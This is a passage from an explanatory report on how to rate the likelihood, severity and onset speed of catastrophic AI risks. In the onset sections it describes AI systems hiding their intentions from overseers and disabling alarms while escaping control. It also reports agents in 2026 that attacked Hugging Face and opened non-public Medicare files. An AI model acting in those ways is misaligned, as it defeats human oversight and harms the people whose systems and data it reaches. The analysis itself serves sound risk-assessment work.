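Researchers can directly measure how much AI changes the success rate, at least for parts of a pathway. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on five laboratory tasks modelled on the process of producing a virus. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks.

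Four of the 77 people with AI finished (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. Only nine people finished in total, and three more in the AI group would have raised the ratio to about 1.4.

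Other results from the trial favour AI slightly. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant across all participants. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In an analysis added after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

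In the invented example, AI made success four times as likely, which is outside both ranges. Applying the trial's main interval to the 0.1% baseline would change the yearly chance of an attack by between −0.8 and +1.6 points. This is a good reason to assume less than a fourfold uplift for novices using mid-2025 models.

The trial is a much weaker guide to other cases. Most participants were undergraduates, and a group with a trained biologist might benefit more from AI, or less. The tasks covered only part of what an attacker would have to do. The models are more than a year old, and newer ones are considerably more capable. Participants often struggled to get accurate answers on one of the harder tasks, a problem that better models or more practice might reduce. Murray and colleagues add that trials can only test AI systems that already exist, and that nobody could run a realistic one on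 elite state hackers. An assessor in late 2026 should treat the trial as a starting point and allow for the possibility that the effect has grown since.

### Converting between periods

Estimates often cover different periods, so assessors have to convert them to a common period before comparing them. Suppose an expert gives a catastrophe a 20% chance over five years. Dividing by five gives 4% a year, which is slightly too low. The chance of avoiding the catastrophe for all five years is 80%, so if the yearly risk is constant, the chance of avoiding it in each year is the fifth root of 0.8, or about 95.6%. The yearly risk is therefore about 4.4%. The error from dividing grows with the probability. For a 90% chance over five years, division gives 18% a year, while the correct figure is about 37%.

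A constant yearly chance is a poor assumption for many AI risks, because models are improving and more people are using them. The alternative is to assume a rising hazard rate, which is the rate at which an event occurs at a given moment if it has not happened yet. Safety standards use "hazard" in a different sense. If the rate doubles every year and the five-year total is still 20%, the chance of a catastrophe in each year, assuming it has not already happened, is about 0.7% in the first year, 1.4% in the second, 2.8% in the third, 5.6% in the fourth and 11% in the fifth.

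The ranking of two risks can depend on the period considered. A risk with a constant 3% chance a year is about four times as likely in the first year as one that starts at 0.7% and doubles each year. But over five years its total probability is 14%, compared with 20% for the growing risk. A ministry with a one-year budget and another planning a five-year building programme could reasonably rank the two risks in opposite orders. An analyst who observed only the first year of the growing risk and assumed a constant rate would estimate 3.5% over five years instead of 20%. The assumption that the rate doubles each year depends largely on forecasts of AI progress, which are themselves uncertain.

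### Asking experts for numbers

When there is no suitable record or trial, assessors have to ask experts. Murray and colleagues used a two-round Delphi study that followed the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). For each input, experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. Earlier research suggests that people judge their own uncertainty better when they choose the limits themselves than when they are asked for, say, a 90% range. The experts also wrote down their reasons, discussed them at an online workshop and then gave a second set of estimates on their own.

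Getting estimates from experts takes a lot of effort. In one study, nine of the 43 cybersecurity specialists approached agreed to take part, and each had to give up to 50 estimates for a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. Even then, one expert gave a figure that was a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently without noticing it, and another gave identical answers for easy and hard benchmark tasks.

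For the remaining eight scenarios, the team used a language model to simulate five invented experts. They also used it on the ransomware scenario to compare its estimates with the human ones. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but its figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. In some cases, the human estimate of the total increase in risk was more than ten times the model's. A ranking that mixed the two kinds of estimate would probably put the human-scored scenario too high.

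The way assessors combine experts' answers also affects the estimate. Suppose three experts give probabilities of 0.01%, 1% and 10%. The ordinary average is 3.7% and the middle answer is 1%. The geometric mean, which multiplies the three figures and takes the cube root, is about 0.5%. Taking the highest answer gives 10%. Each method has its defenders, but a ranking should use the same method for every risk.

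Assessors also need to know how reliable the experts' estimates are. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Assessors can check this for questions that resolve quickly, such as how many ransomware attacks there will be next year, but checking it for catastrophes is almost impossible. If an expert says that an event has a 1% chance each year, the chance that ten years will pass without it is 90% if the expert is right and 66% if the true figure is 4%. A decade without the event would therefore be weak evidence of which figure was correct.

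Experts could agree with one another and still all be far from the truth, as Murray and colleagues point out. They tested whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average, and found that some did and others hardly did. Specialists who reviewed the AI version of probabilistic risk assessment suggested that assessors do calibration exercises before they begin. These would help identify people who are badly overconfident on ordinary questions, but someone who does well on those may still be wrong about a one-in-a-thousand event.

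### Whether the numbers are too precise

Many people object that figures like these look more exact than they are. "3.9%" looks like a measurement even when someone has made up all the inputs. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision, especially when people use them to compare risks in different fields or to allocate resources. People use rankings of catastrophic AI risks for both purposes.

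However, an official who ranks epidemics above cyberattacks without using numbers is still guessing how likely each one is. Two experts may both call an attack "unlikely" when one means one in ten and the other means one in a thousand. Murray and colleagues argue that publishing figures lets experts find exactly where they disagree. These two might find that they agree on an attacker's chance of success and differ only over how many groups would try.

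Wide bands also help, because they avoid implying more precision than the evidence supports. But if the bands change at each power of ten, they separate risks of 0.9% and 1.1% while grouping 1.1% with 9%. It is therefore better to publish the underlying range as well as the band.

Caputo and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, a margin that makes it harder to place a dangerous system in too low a category. The buffer would be larger where measurement is less reliable and the potential harm is greater. Anyone who uses a buffer in a ranking should also show the estimate without it, so that readers can tell a likely risk from a poorly understood one.

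Even with these methods, some estimates are too uncertain to compare with others. In the attack example, AI could change the yearly chance by anything from a cut of about 5 percentage points to a rise of 29. If another risk has a range of 1% to 5%, nobody can say which of the two should rank higher on likelihood. The calculation can still help decide what to study next. The success rate with AI made the biggest difference in the table, so a better trial would probably improve the ranking more than another survey about the baseline.

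When the error bars on a numerical estimate are unacceptably large, Caputo and colleagues recommend using a set of representative scenarios instead. They regard loss of control as especially hard to quantify because its possible outcomes vary so much. Assessors should still rank such a risk. If its likelihood is left blank, a spreadsheet may sort it to the bottom, as though it had been judged improbable. Entering a very wide band, with a note that the band rests on judgement alone, would avoid this.

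## Rating severity

Most severity scales have five levels. Curtis and Carey prefer five because a three-point scale leaves too many risks tied, while assessors using a ten-point scale are tempted to argue about whether a risk is a six or a seven. Each level needs anchors, which are descriptions or figures showing what belongs there for each kind of harm. Without them, one assessor could rate a harm "major" and another could rate the same harm "moderate".

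### Three scales compared

Curtis and Carey's sample scale for businesses rates an event by the worst level it reaches on any criterion. An event that costs little but kills a customer gets a 5, and so does one that makes multiple senior leaders leave. The guide leaves the financial thresholds blank for each company to fill in.

The alternative is to average the criteria, which can hide a very high score on one of them. If a blackout scores 5 for deaths and 1 for four other kinds of harm, its average is 1.8. The UK government used to calculate the impact of national emergencies as the mean of five scores. Its current approach is closer to the business rule. According to *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK government, 2026), the most severe consequences drive the impact score across seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, international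 order and the environment.

The Delphi study's rubric covers ten kinds of harm, from physical injury to loss of privacy. Experts had to rate severity at the highest level that any kind of harm reached. MIT FutureTech, a research group that worked on the study, has published the full rubric.

| Level | Curtis and Carey: injuries and deaths | UK register: deaths | UK register: economic cost | Delphi study: deaths and injuries | Delphi study: financial loss |
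|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Significant injuries or deaths | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions of pounds | More than 1 million deaths, or an existential threat | $100 billion to over $10 trillion |
| 4 | Limited hospital stays | 201–1,000 | Billions | 100 to 1 million deaths | $100 million–$10 billion |
| 3 | Out-patient treatment | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions | 1–99 deaths | $1 million–$100 million |
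| 2 | No or minor injuries | 9–40 | Tens of millions | Moderate to severe injuries | $10,000–$1 million |
| 1 | No injuries | 1–8 | Millions | No or minor injuries | Under $10,000 |

The British figures come from the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025). They probably still apply, since Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* gives the same limits for level 3 in the register's 2026 edition.

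A severity score means little unless the scale is given with it. Judged on deaths alone, an accident that killed one person would score 5 on the business scale, 1 on the British scale and 3 on the Delphi scale. One that killed 500,000 people would score 5, 5 and 4 on the same scales.

The British scale also counts mainly domestic harm, even when the event happens abroad. The 2026 guide puts a nuclear miscalculation between other countries in the same impact band as a British heatwave. That may suit a government planning its own emergency services, but it would badly understate the severity of an AI catastrophe that began elsewhere. The register covers only acute risks, meaning sudden events that need an emergency response. The UK government classes AI as a chronic risk and assesses it by a separate method, so gradual loss of control would get no score on this scale.

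### Whether anchors at the same level are equivalent

The highest-level rule works only if the anchors at each level describe roughly equal harms. Governments can check this for deaths and money using the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people would collectively pay to prevent one death, estimated from what they will pay to reduce small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, they are paying $13.7 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation used that value for analyses with a base year of 2024.

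At the American value of $13.7 million per death, 1 million deaths come to $13.7 trillion. That is roughly an eighth of the world's yearly economic output, and 137 times the $100 billion that the Delphi rubric places at the same level. To match $100 billion, the threshold would be about 7,300 deaths. Even at a tenth of the American value, a million deaths would come to nearly 14 times the financial threshold.

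These values come from choices such as buying a safer car or accepting a dangerous job, and nobody knows whether they still apply when a million people die at once and the economy fails. Richer people can also pay more for safety, so a global scale based on what people will pay would count a death in a poor country as a smaller harm. Most assessors would reject that and use one value for everyone. Correcting for these problems is unlikely to close a 137-fold gap.

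Every scale implies a price for a life, which is the smallest loss at a level divided by the smallest number of deaths at that level. On the British scale, the price rises from £1 million at level 1 to about £10 million at level 5, because the cost bands grow faster than the bands for deaths. On the Delphi scale, it falls from $1 million at levels 3 and 4 to $100,000 at level 5. A purely financial disaster can therefore reach the top of the Delphi scale far more easily than a deadly one.

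Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold for a catastrophe at $10 billion, which would have implied a price of only $10,000. They raised it after pilot tests because some AI risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. However, they left the top of level 4 at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion doesn't fit any level.

The anchors for intangible harms are harder to defend. A privacy breach affecting more than 1 million people counts as level 4, alongside disasters that kill hundreds of thousands. Under the highest-level rule, a leak of 2 million customer records with no other consequences would outrank an explosion that killed 90 people, an ordering few people would agree with.

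"Authoritarian lock-in", meaning authoritarian rule that nobody can reverse, is at level 5, alongside 1 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues suggest that it belongs nearer to 100 million deaths. One way to test this is to convert both harms into years of life. If each death takes away 40 years of life, 1 million deaths take away 40 million. If lock-in makes each year of life 5% worse for 4 billion people, the loss is equivalent to 200 million years of life every year. At that rate, the harm from lock-in would pass that of 1 million deaths within three months and that of 100 million deaths after 20 years.

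With 1 billion people and a loss of 1%, lock-in would take four years to match 1 million deaths and 400 years to match 100 million. All these inputs are invented, and some people would refuse to trade liberty against lives at any exchange rate. But the comparison depends heavily on how long lock-in lasts. The rubric places an "authoritarian takeover" at level 4, so an assessor who expects a regime to fall eventually may score the same seizure of power lower than one who expects it to last. The scenario should specify how many people would live under the regime and for how long.

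### Dividing the top level

A scale that ends at "more than 1 million deaths" gives the same score to an epidemic that kills 2 million people and to human extinction, which would kill about 8 billion. The Delphi rubric explicitly puts an existential threat in the same category as 1 million deaths. That is tolerable in a survey covering everything from biased hiring software to engineered epidemics, but in a ranking of catastrophes alone, nearly every entry would get the top score of 5.

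The obvious fix is to extend the scale upwards by factors of ten: 1 to 10 million deaths, 10 to 100 million, 100 million to 1 billion, and more than 1 billion with some survivors. Extinction needs its own level because nobody would be left to recover. Lock-in needs a separate scale for how many people it affects and for how long.

Averages can hide the same differences. The Delphi experts spread 100 points across the five levels to show how likely each was. Two risks, dangerous capabilities and competition between developers, had the same mean severity of 3.49, although the experts gave the first a 21.5% chance of catastrophe and the second 16.6%. Averaging treats the step from 4 to 5 as equal to the step from 1 to 2, which seriously distorts the results on a scale whose levels grow by factors of a hundred or more.

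### Curves of frequency against deaths

A single severity score also can't show the range of outcomes a scenario could have. The same cyberattack could kill nobody or thousands. Engineers who assess dams and chemical plants often show the whole range as a frequency–number (F–N) curve. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, and the vertical axis shows how often events that kill at least that many people happen. Both axes usually rise in powers of ten.

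Here are three points from the curves of two invented risks.

| Deaths | Yearly chance of a cyberattack killing at least this many | Yearly chance of an epidemic killing at least this many |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 1 million | 0.001% | 0.1% |

The cyberattack is ten times as likely as the epidemic to kill at least 100 people, but the epidemic is a hundred times as likely to kill at least a million. The curves cross between 100 and 10,000 deaths, so which risk ranks first depends on the threshold. Someone using California's threshold of 50 deaths could rank the two risks differently from someone using the Delphi threshold, even if both used the same curves.

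Regulators can draw a limit on the same chart. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), proposed treating an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. Dutch guidance for hazardous installations has used a limit of one in 100,000 a year for ten or more deaths and one in 10 million a year for 100 or more. This limit becomes a hundred times stricter when deaths rise tenfold, which reflects a judgement that one large disaster is worse than many small ones with the same total deaths. An assessor ranking AI risks has to decide whether to give large disasters the same extra weight.

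For most AI risks, the curve would have to come from expert opinion. Adding up the Delphi experts' points from the top severity level down gives a rough version, but it mixes deaths with other harms, and its scale stops too low to distinguish one catastrophe from a worse one.

### Heavy tails and return periods

For some kinds of disaster, rare events account for most of the total harm. Statisticians call such losses heavy-tailed. Wealth is also heavy-tailed, because one billionaire in a crowd of 1,000 can own more than everyone else combined. Height is thin-tailed, since the tallest person in that crowd hardly affects the average.

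How much the largest events matter depends on how quickly frequency falls as death tolls rise. If events at least ten times as deadly are a tenth as frequent, each tenfold range of death tolls contributes the same number of expected deaths. If frequency falls faster than that, small events contribute more, and if it falls more slowly, large ones do. Suppose events at least ten times as deadly are only about 3.2 times as rare, over a range from 100 deaths to 8 billion. About one event in 4,000 would then kill 800 million people or more, and these events would account for roughly two-thirds of all expected deaths. A historical record of 100 events would have about a 98% chance of containing no event that large.

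Real epidemics may behave somewhat like this. Cirillo and Taleb, in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020), analysed epidemic death tolls going back about 2,500 years and found a tail so heavy that the past average is a poor guide to the expected loss. No one knows whether AI catastrophes have a similar tail. A self-spreading harm, such as an engineered pathogen, seems more likely to have one than an attack on one power station, because the number of people who depend on the station limits the damage.

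Assessors commonly score a "reasonable worst case", which the UK government defines as the worst plausible version of a risk, once planners have excluded highly unlikely extremes. Excluding those extremes keeps flood planning realistic, but for a heavy-tailed risk it could leave out the events that cause most of the expected harm. Assessors could instead report two figures, one for the reasonable worst case and one for the extreme.

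Insurers describe extreme losses by their return periods. A one-in-200-year loss has a 0.5% chance of being equalled or exceeded in any year, and European rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive a year that bad. The chance of at least one such loss over 50 years is about 22%, although people take the name to mean that one is two centuries away.

Return periods can be used to compare risks at the same level of rarity, for instance by how many people each would kill in a one-in-1,000-year event. But the loss at a given return period shows only where the tail begins. Two risks could both have a one-in-200-year loss of $10 billion, while the average loss beyond that point is $12 billion for one and $200 billion for the other. Insurers can calculate that average too, but it matters more for ranking catastrophes than it does for them. An insurer cannot pay out more than it has,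 so any loss large enough to bankrupt it has much the same effect on its owners, and the public bears the rest.

### Extinction and irreversible harm

The hardest question about severity is whether extinction is bad for reasons beyond the deaths of everyone alive. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. Most people would say that the greater difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the survivors of the first could rebuild and civilisation might continue for a very long time.

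Nick Bostrom estimated in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) that there could be at least 10¹⁶ future lives if Earth could support a billion people at a time for another billion years. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth at least 100 million lives in expectation. On this view, extinction would outrank every other harm at almost any probability.

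Critics object that this lets tiny probabilities dominate decisions. A one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10¹⁶ lives is worth 10,000 lives in expectation, so it would take priority over a programme certain to save 9,000 people. Yet nobody can distinguish a one-in-a-trillion chance from one in a quadrillion, and that difference would reverse the decision. Anyone seeking money for a favoured project could put it ahead of others by claiming that it very slightly reduces the risk of extinction.

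Those who prioritise preventing extinction can answer that the probabilities are not tiny. Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament in which subject specialists put the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%, while superforecasters, who have strong records on ordinary questions, put it at about 0.4%. Even the lower figure implies more than 30 million expected deaths among 8 billion people, without counting future generations. This is a good reason to rank extinction high, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because neither group has a record of predicting extinctions and any single safeguard might change the probability by only a minute amount.

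Another response to tiny probabilities is to ignore those below some cut-off, such as one in a million. But an assessor could then divide a serious risk into thousands of scenarios, each below the cut-off, and ignore the whole risk. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, argue that every theory must accept one of three unappealing options: let tiny chances of enormous gains dominate, sometimes refuse a vastly larger gain to avoid a tiny extra risk, or give up the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C.

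David Thorstad instead disputes how long humanity's future is likely to be. If the risk of extinction were 20% in every century, humanity would complete only four more centuries on average. Removing all of this century's risk would raise that to five, a gain of one century rather than a billion years. The gain would be vast only if the danger were temporary, so that people who survived the next century or two became much safer. Many of those most worried about AI believe this, but the claim needs its own evidence.

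There is also a case for giving irreversible harm extra weight that doesn't rely on vast numbers. People can learn from a reversible mistake and correct it, but extinction or permanent dictatorship would remove that chance, including the chance to discover that today's values were wrong. Under the EU's AI Act, reversibility is also one of the factors in deciding which uses of AI to add to the high-risk list. But every death is irreversible, as is the loss of a rare beetle species, so irreversibility has to be weighed alongside the size of the harm, and there is no agreed way to combine the two.

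A ranking can still be useful to people on both sides of this dispute. Assessors can score extinction by the deaths of people now alive, then show separately how the order changes if future generations count. Officials can act on a risk that is near the top of both rankings without resolving the dispute. If a risk rises only in the second ranking, they should know that its position depends on a contested view about the value of the future.

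## Rating speed of onset

Managers in business and universities already rate speed of onset. The sample scale from Curtis and Carey has five levels.

| Rating | Label | Onset |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Very high | Instantaneous, with little or no warning |
| 4 | High | Days to a few weeks |
| 3 | Medium | A few months |
| 2 | Low | Several months |
| 1 | Very low | A year or more |

Curtis and Carey apply the scale to an invented company. Of its twelve most serious risks, only a breach of American anti-bribery law gets a 5, while the arrival of local competitors gets a 1.

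*Impact, Likelihood and Velocity*, Georgetown University's current guide to rating risks, rates velocity as high if the university would feel the effects in under 3 months, medium at 3 to 9 months and low beyond that. It also rates how much time there would be to plan a reaction before the serious consequences arrive.

Both scales are too coarse for AI. Trading algorithms could crash a market in ten minutes, while people might lose control of their institutions over 20 years, about a million times as long. A blackout that begins six hours after an attack does not fit on the business scale, which jumps from "instantaneous" to days. That blackout would rate high on Georgetown's measure of time to impact, but so would an epidemic that took ten weeks to spread. At the slow end, both scales give the same rating to a harm that takes 18 months and one that takes 30 years.

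### A scale in powers of ten

One way to cover that range is to make each band ten times as long as the one before. Starting from one minute and rounding to familiar units gives nine bands. The right-hand column is a rough judgement of who could still respond in time.

| Time from trigger to harm | Who or what could respond in time |
|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | Automatic shutdown only |
| 1–10 minutes | An operator already watching the system |
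| 10 minutes–2 hours | Staff on shift, with a rehearsed plan |
| 2–17 hours | Specialists on call |
| 17 hours–1 week | Crisis teams in companies and governments |
| 1–10 weeks | Governments using emergency powers and existing stockpiles |
| 10 weeks–2 years | Vaccine developers, and legislatures passing urgent laws |
| 2–20 years | Ordinary legislation, treaties and new infrastructure |
| Over 20 years | Several governments in succession |

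Many scenarios will span more than one band. If an attack could take from 20 minutes to five days to cause a blackout, the assessor should record the whole range, because a single middle value would hide the possibility that the staff on shift have to deal with the attack alone.

### The reaction margin

An onset time is useful only when compared with the time a response would take. A car crash is over in a fraction of a second, but an airbag can inflate even faster. Damage to the ozone layer, which Chin uses as a precedent for environmental harm from AI, took decades, and the response was still late. Scientists proposed in 1974 that chemicals used in refrigerators might be destroying the ozone layer, but governments did not sign a treaty to phase them out until 1987, and it took effect in 1989. Researchers believe the damage increased skin cancer around the world.

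The reaction margin puts this comparison into units of time:

Reaction margin = speed of onset − (time to detect + time to decide + time to act)

Suppose an attack would black out a region in four hours. The grid's operators need three hours to notice it, one hour to agree to disconnect the affected computers and two hours to disconnect them. The response takes six hours, so the margin is minus two hours and the region loses power. Software that detected the intrusion in half an hour would cut the response to three and a half hours. The margin would then be plus half an hour, even though the attack was just as fast.

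The assessor has to estimate the onset time in this formula as if nobody responds. Otherwise they would count a good response twice, because it would both lengthen the onset time and shorten the response time. They also have to calculate a separate margin for each harm. If hospital generators have fuel for three days and officials can organise deliveries in two, the margin for deaths in those hospitals is plus one day, although the margin for the blackout itself was negative.

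An average margin can be misleading. Suppose an attack needs eight hours, and the operators can respond in five hours on a weekday but need twelve at a weekend. The margin is plus three hours on weekdays and minus four at weekends. This averages out at plus one hour over the week, but an attacker who knew the response times would strike at the weekend.

A warning that comes before the trigger counts as negative detection time. If the police learn of an attack a day before it starts, the detection time is minus 24 hours. For harms that unfold in minutes, an early warning or an automatic safeguard may be the only way to get a positive margin.

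### Similar measures in safety engineering

Engineers in several industries already compare how quickly harm arrives with how quickly people can respond. Alongside core damage frequency, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Regulatory Guide 1.174 uses large early release frequency, the yearly frequency of accidents in which a large amount of radioactive material escapes before the authorities can effectively evacuate people living nearby. The benchmark is one in 100,000 a year, a tenth of the benchmark for core damage. Whether a release counts as early depends on how long evacuation takes, so the same release might be early near a crowded city but not in open country. The measure is in effect the frequency of large releases with a negative reaction margin for evacuation.

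Chemical engineers use a measure called process safety time. IEC 61511, an international standard for automatic safety systems in process plants, defines it as the time between a failure and the hazardous event that would follow if the safety system did nothing. If a valve sticks open and a tank would overflow 20 minutes later, the process safety time is 20 minutes. Many engineers aim to complete the response within half that time, or ten minutes in this example. This rule of thumb leaves more spare time for slower processes, where estimates can be wrong by hours instead of seconds. AI assessors could also set the margin as a fraction of the time available, because a one-hour margin that is generous for a two-hour attack would be negligible for an epidemic.

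For road vehicles, ISO 26262 defines the fault-tolerant time interval as the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if the car's safety mechanisms don't act. Suppose a steering fault could push a car out of its lane in 500 milliseconds. If the electronics need 100 milliseconds to detect the fault and 200 to cut power to the motor, 200 milliseconds are left.

Whether some hazards cause harm depends on how the driver reacts, so the standard also rates controllability. A hazard is in the easiest of the three main classes if at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm, in the middle class if at least 90% could, and in the hardest class if fewer could. This kind of rating is useful when many people have to respond separately. For a regional blackout, an assessor could estimate the share of hospitals that would get more fuel in time, instead of giving one margin for all of them.

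These methods rely on tests that are seldom possible for AI catastrophes. A carmaker can create the same steering fault hundreds of times and measure what happens. AI catastrophes may also be harder to detect than steering faults, because a human attacker can disable alarms and an AI system trying to escape control might do the same. Someone assessing AI risks should therefore treat a small positive margin with more suspicion than a car designer would.

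### Response times in two incidents from 2026

Actual response times are available from two recent incidents. From 11 to 13 July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, according to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the incident, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably been responsible, and it moved to contain them.

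OpenAI could have switched the agents off, so its response time matters most here. OpenAI traced them about nine days after the attack began, but the attack was over in about two. Its margin for preventing the intrusion was therefore roughly minus seven days. Hugging Face's margin could have been quite different, because a company may detect and block an intruder well before announcing it.

News of the other incident took much longer to reach the people affected. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government heard about it on 10 September, 84 days later. Confidentiality was lost as soon as the agent opened the files, and no later response could have prevented that. A response could still have limited any further misuse of the information, but only once the government knew. When one organisation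 detects a problem and another has to act on it, the response time must include the time it takes to pass on the warning.

Neither incident was a catastrophe, and two cases can't establish a typical response time. Companies may stop other incidents within minutes and never publicise them, and some incidents may still be undetected. But an assessor who assumes a developer would notice and stop a misbehaving agent within an hour has to explain why the response would be so much faster than the one in July.

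### Ratings for four scenarios

The ratings below are judgements based on the scale above. They could change with a different trigger or a different harm.

| Scenario | Harm being timed | Onset if nobody responds | Time needed to respond | Reaction margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on a power grid | Regional blackout | 2–17 hours | Hours to days | Probably negative |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 million deaths | 10 weeks–2 years | Weeks for restrictions, about a year for a new vaccine | Positive for restrictions, negative for a vaccine |
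| Sudden loss of control | Nobody can shut the AI down | Minutes to 10 weeks | Unknown, and possibly unlimited | Probably negative |
| Gradual loss of control | People can no longer take back control | 2 to over 20 years | A decade or more | Could be either |

The cyberattack gets a fast rating because computers carry out its final stage. The attackers may have spent months inside the grid's systems beforehand, and the margin would be strongly positive if they were found during that time. The UK government warns that a total grid failure would instantly cut power to anyone without a generator, and that water, sewage, communications and fuel distribution would also fail rapidly. The loss of fuel distribution could eliminate the extra day in the hospital example, because officials would be trying to deliver fuel while the system for distributing it was failing.

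A pandemic is slower because a disease has to spread from person to person. Suppose 100 people are infected at first and the number doubles every five days. After 100 days there would be about 100 million infections, and if the disease killed 1% of those infected, about a million people would die, most of them within a few more weeks. If doctors recognised the outbreak on day 30 and restrictions began two weeks later, about 45,000 people would have been infected by then, and effective restrictions could still prevent most of the million deaths.

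A new vaccine would probably come too late. In 2020, Britain approved the first coronavirus vaccine to come through large trials nearly eleven months after the virus's genome was published. At the same pace, a vaccine would arrive roughly eight months after the millionth death in this example. Real epidemics slow down as people change their behaviour, and vaccine developers may be faster next time. But each five-day delay early in the outbreak would double the number of infections, so faster detection is valuable even though the whole disaster takes months.

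Sudden loss of control has the widest range of possible speeds. An AI system might copy itself to computers beyond its developer's reach within minutes, but Chin's fictional example also involves building drones and biological weapons, which would take longer. The response time is even harder to estimate. If monitoring caught a fairly weak system misbehaving, its developer could perhaps shut it down quickly. A system much more capable than its overseers might hide its intentions until it was too late to stop it.

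Chin's precedent for sudden loss of control is the military coup in Chile on 11 September 1973, which ended 46 years of democratic rule. Six months earlier, the governing coalition had increased its share of the vote from 36% to 44%. Anyone who judged the government's security by its election results would have been reassured, but officers were planning the coup in secret. Because the coup was entirely the work of humans, it is weak evidence of how likely an AI takeover is, but it shows how preparations can go unnoticed when people watch the wrong signs.

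### Decisive and accumulative catastrophes

A slow build-up can end suddenly, as in the Flash Crash. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two routes to human extinction or irreversible decline. Decisive risks involve an abrupt, large-scale event caused by a superintelligent AI. Accumulative risks build up through smaller disruptions that weaken society until one event triggers an irreversible collapse.

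Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with an imaginary world in 2040. Fake media have made rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals can easily break into household devices, surveillance has spread even in democracies, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. Civilisation survives all of this. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Already unstable financial markets collapse, distrust and disinformation hamper the recovery, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

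The build-up in this story takes more than a decade, but the collapse might take only weeks or months after the attack. An assessor should record both periods, because governments could use the build-up to repair trust and strengthen infrastructure, while the collapse would leave time only for emergency measures. Kasirzadeh similarly recommends centralised oversight of advanced AI and a quick response for decisive risks. For accumulative risks, she recommends a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share their findings, much as financial regulators look for threats to the whole banking system.

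Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without causing human extinction or a permanent global decline, and replies that today's world is much more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when it disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread quickly, but much weaker evidence that a collapse would be permanent, since most economies were growing again within a couple of years.

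Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting disruptions. Kasirzadeh answers that this complexity makes monitoring more important, because monitoring could reveal when society was approaching a critical threshold. However, the paper doesn't establish where such thresholds lie. Until someone does, assessors may be able to tell that society is becoming more fragile, but not how much time is left before it reaches a threshold.

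### Whether slow harms are safer

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a loss of control that would require neither a triggering event nor an AI system plotting against people. It argues that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. Workers receive about 60% of American national income, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. If AI did most of this work better and more cheaply, companies and governments would have less reason to look after people. The paper compares this with countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

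A slow harm like this may seem safer than a fast one because people would have years to notice it, try different remedies and correct their mistakes. New technology has also usually made people better off overall, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge. The ozone treaty came late, but it still led countries to phase out the chemicals.

However, people may not see gradual disempowerment as a harm while it is happening. Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy that grows rapidly and a government that reduces crime and runs better public services, even as people lose their influence over both. Such a country would be doing well by the usual measures. Ozone depletion was easier to recognise as a harm, because scientists could measure the damage and hardly anyone wanted it.

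People who did notice might still struggle to stop it. A company that kept humans in charge could lose business to rivals that didn't, and countries would face similar pressure from one another. Remedies could also create new dangers. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, citizens would rely on the state for money, and the state would no longer need their taxes. Citizens might then have little leverage if the government cut the payments or restricted their rights.

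People could also permanently lose control before anyone visibly suffers. Suppose they lose the ability to reverse their dependence on AI in year 12, but widespread hardship begins only in year 20. If society needs ten years to respond, it would finish in time by starting in year 1, but 18 years too late if it waited for the hardship. For a gradual harm, the onset time should therefore end at the point of no return, even if the suffering comes much later.

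Nobody knows when that point would come, or whether there is one. Kulveit and colleagues argue from incentives and historical comparisons, which can't supply a date. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios including theirs and Kasirzadeh's, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A long pause would give people more time to respond.

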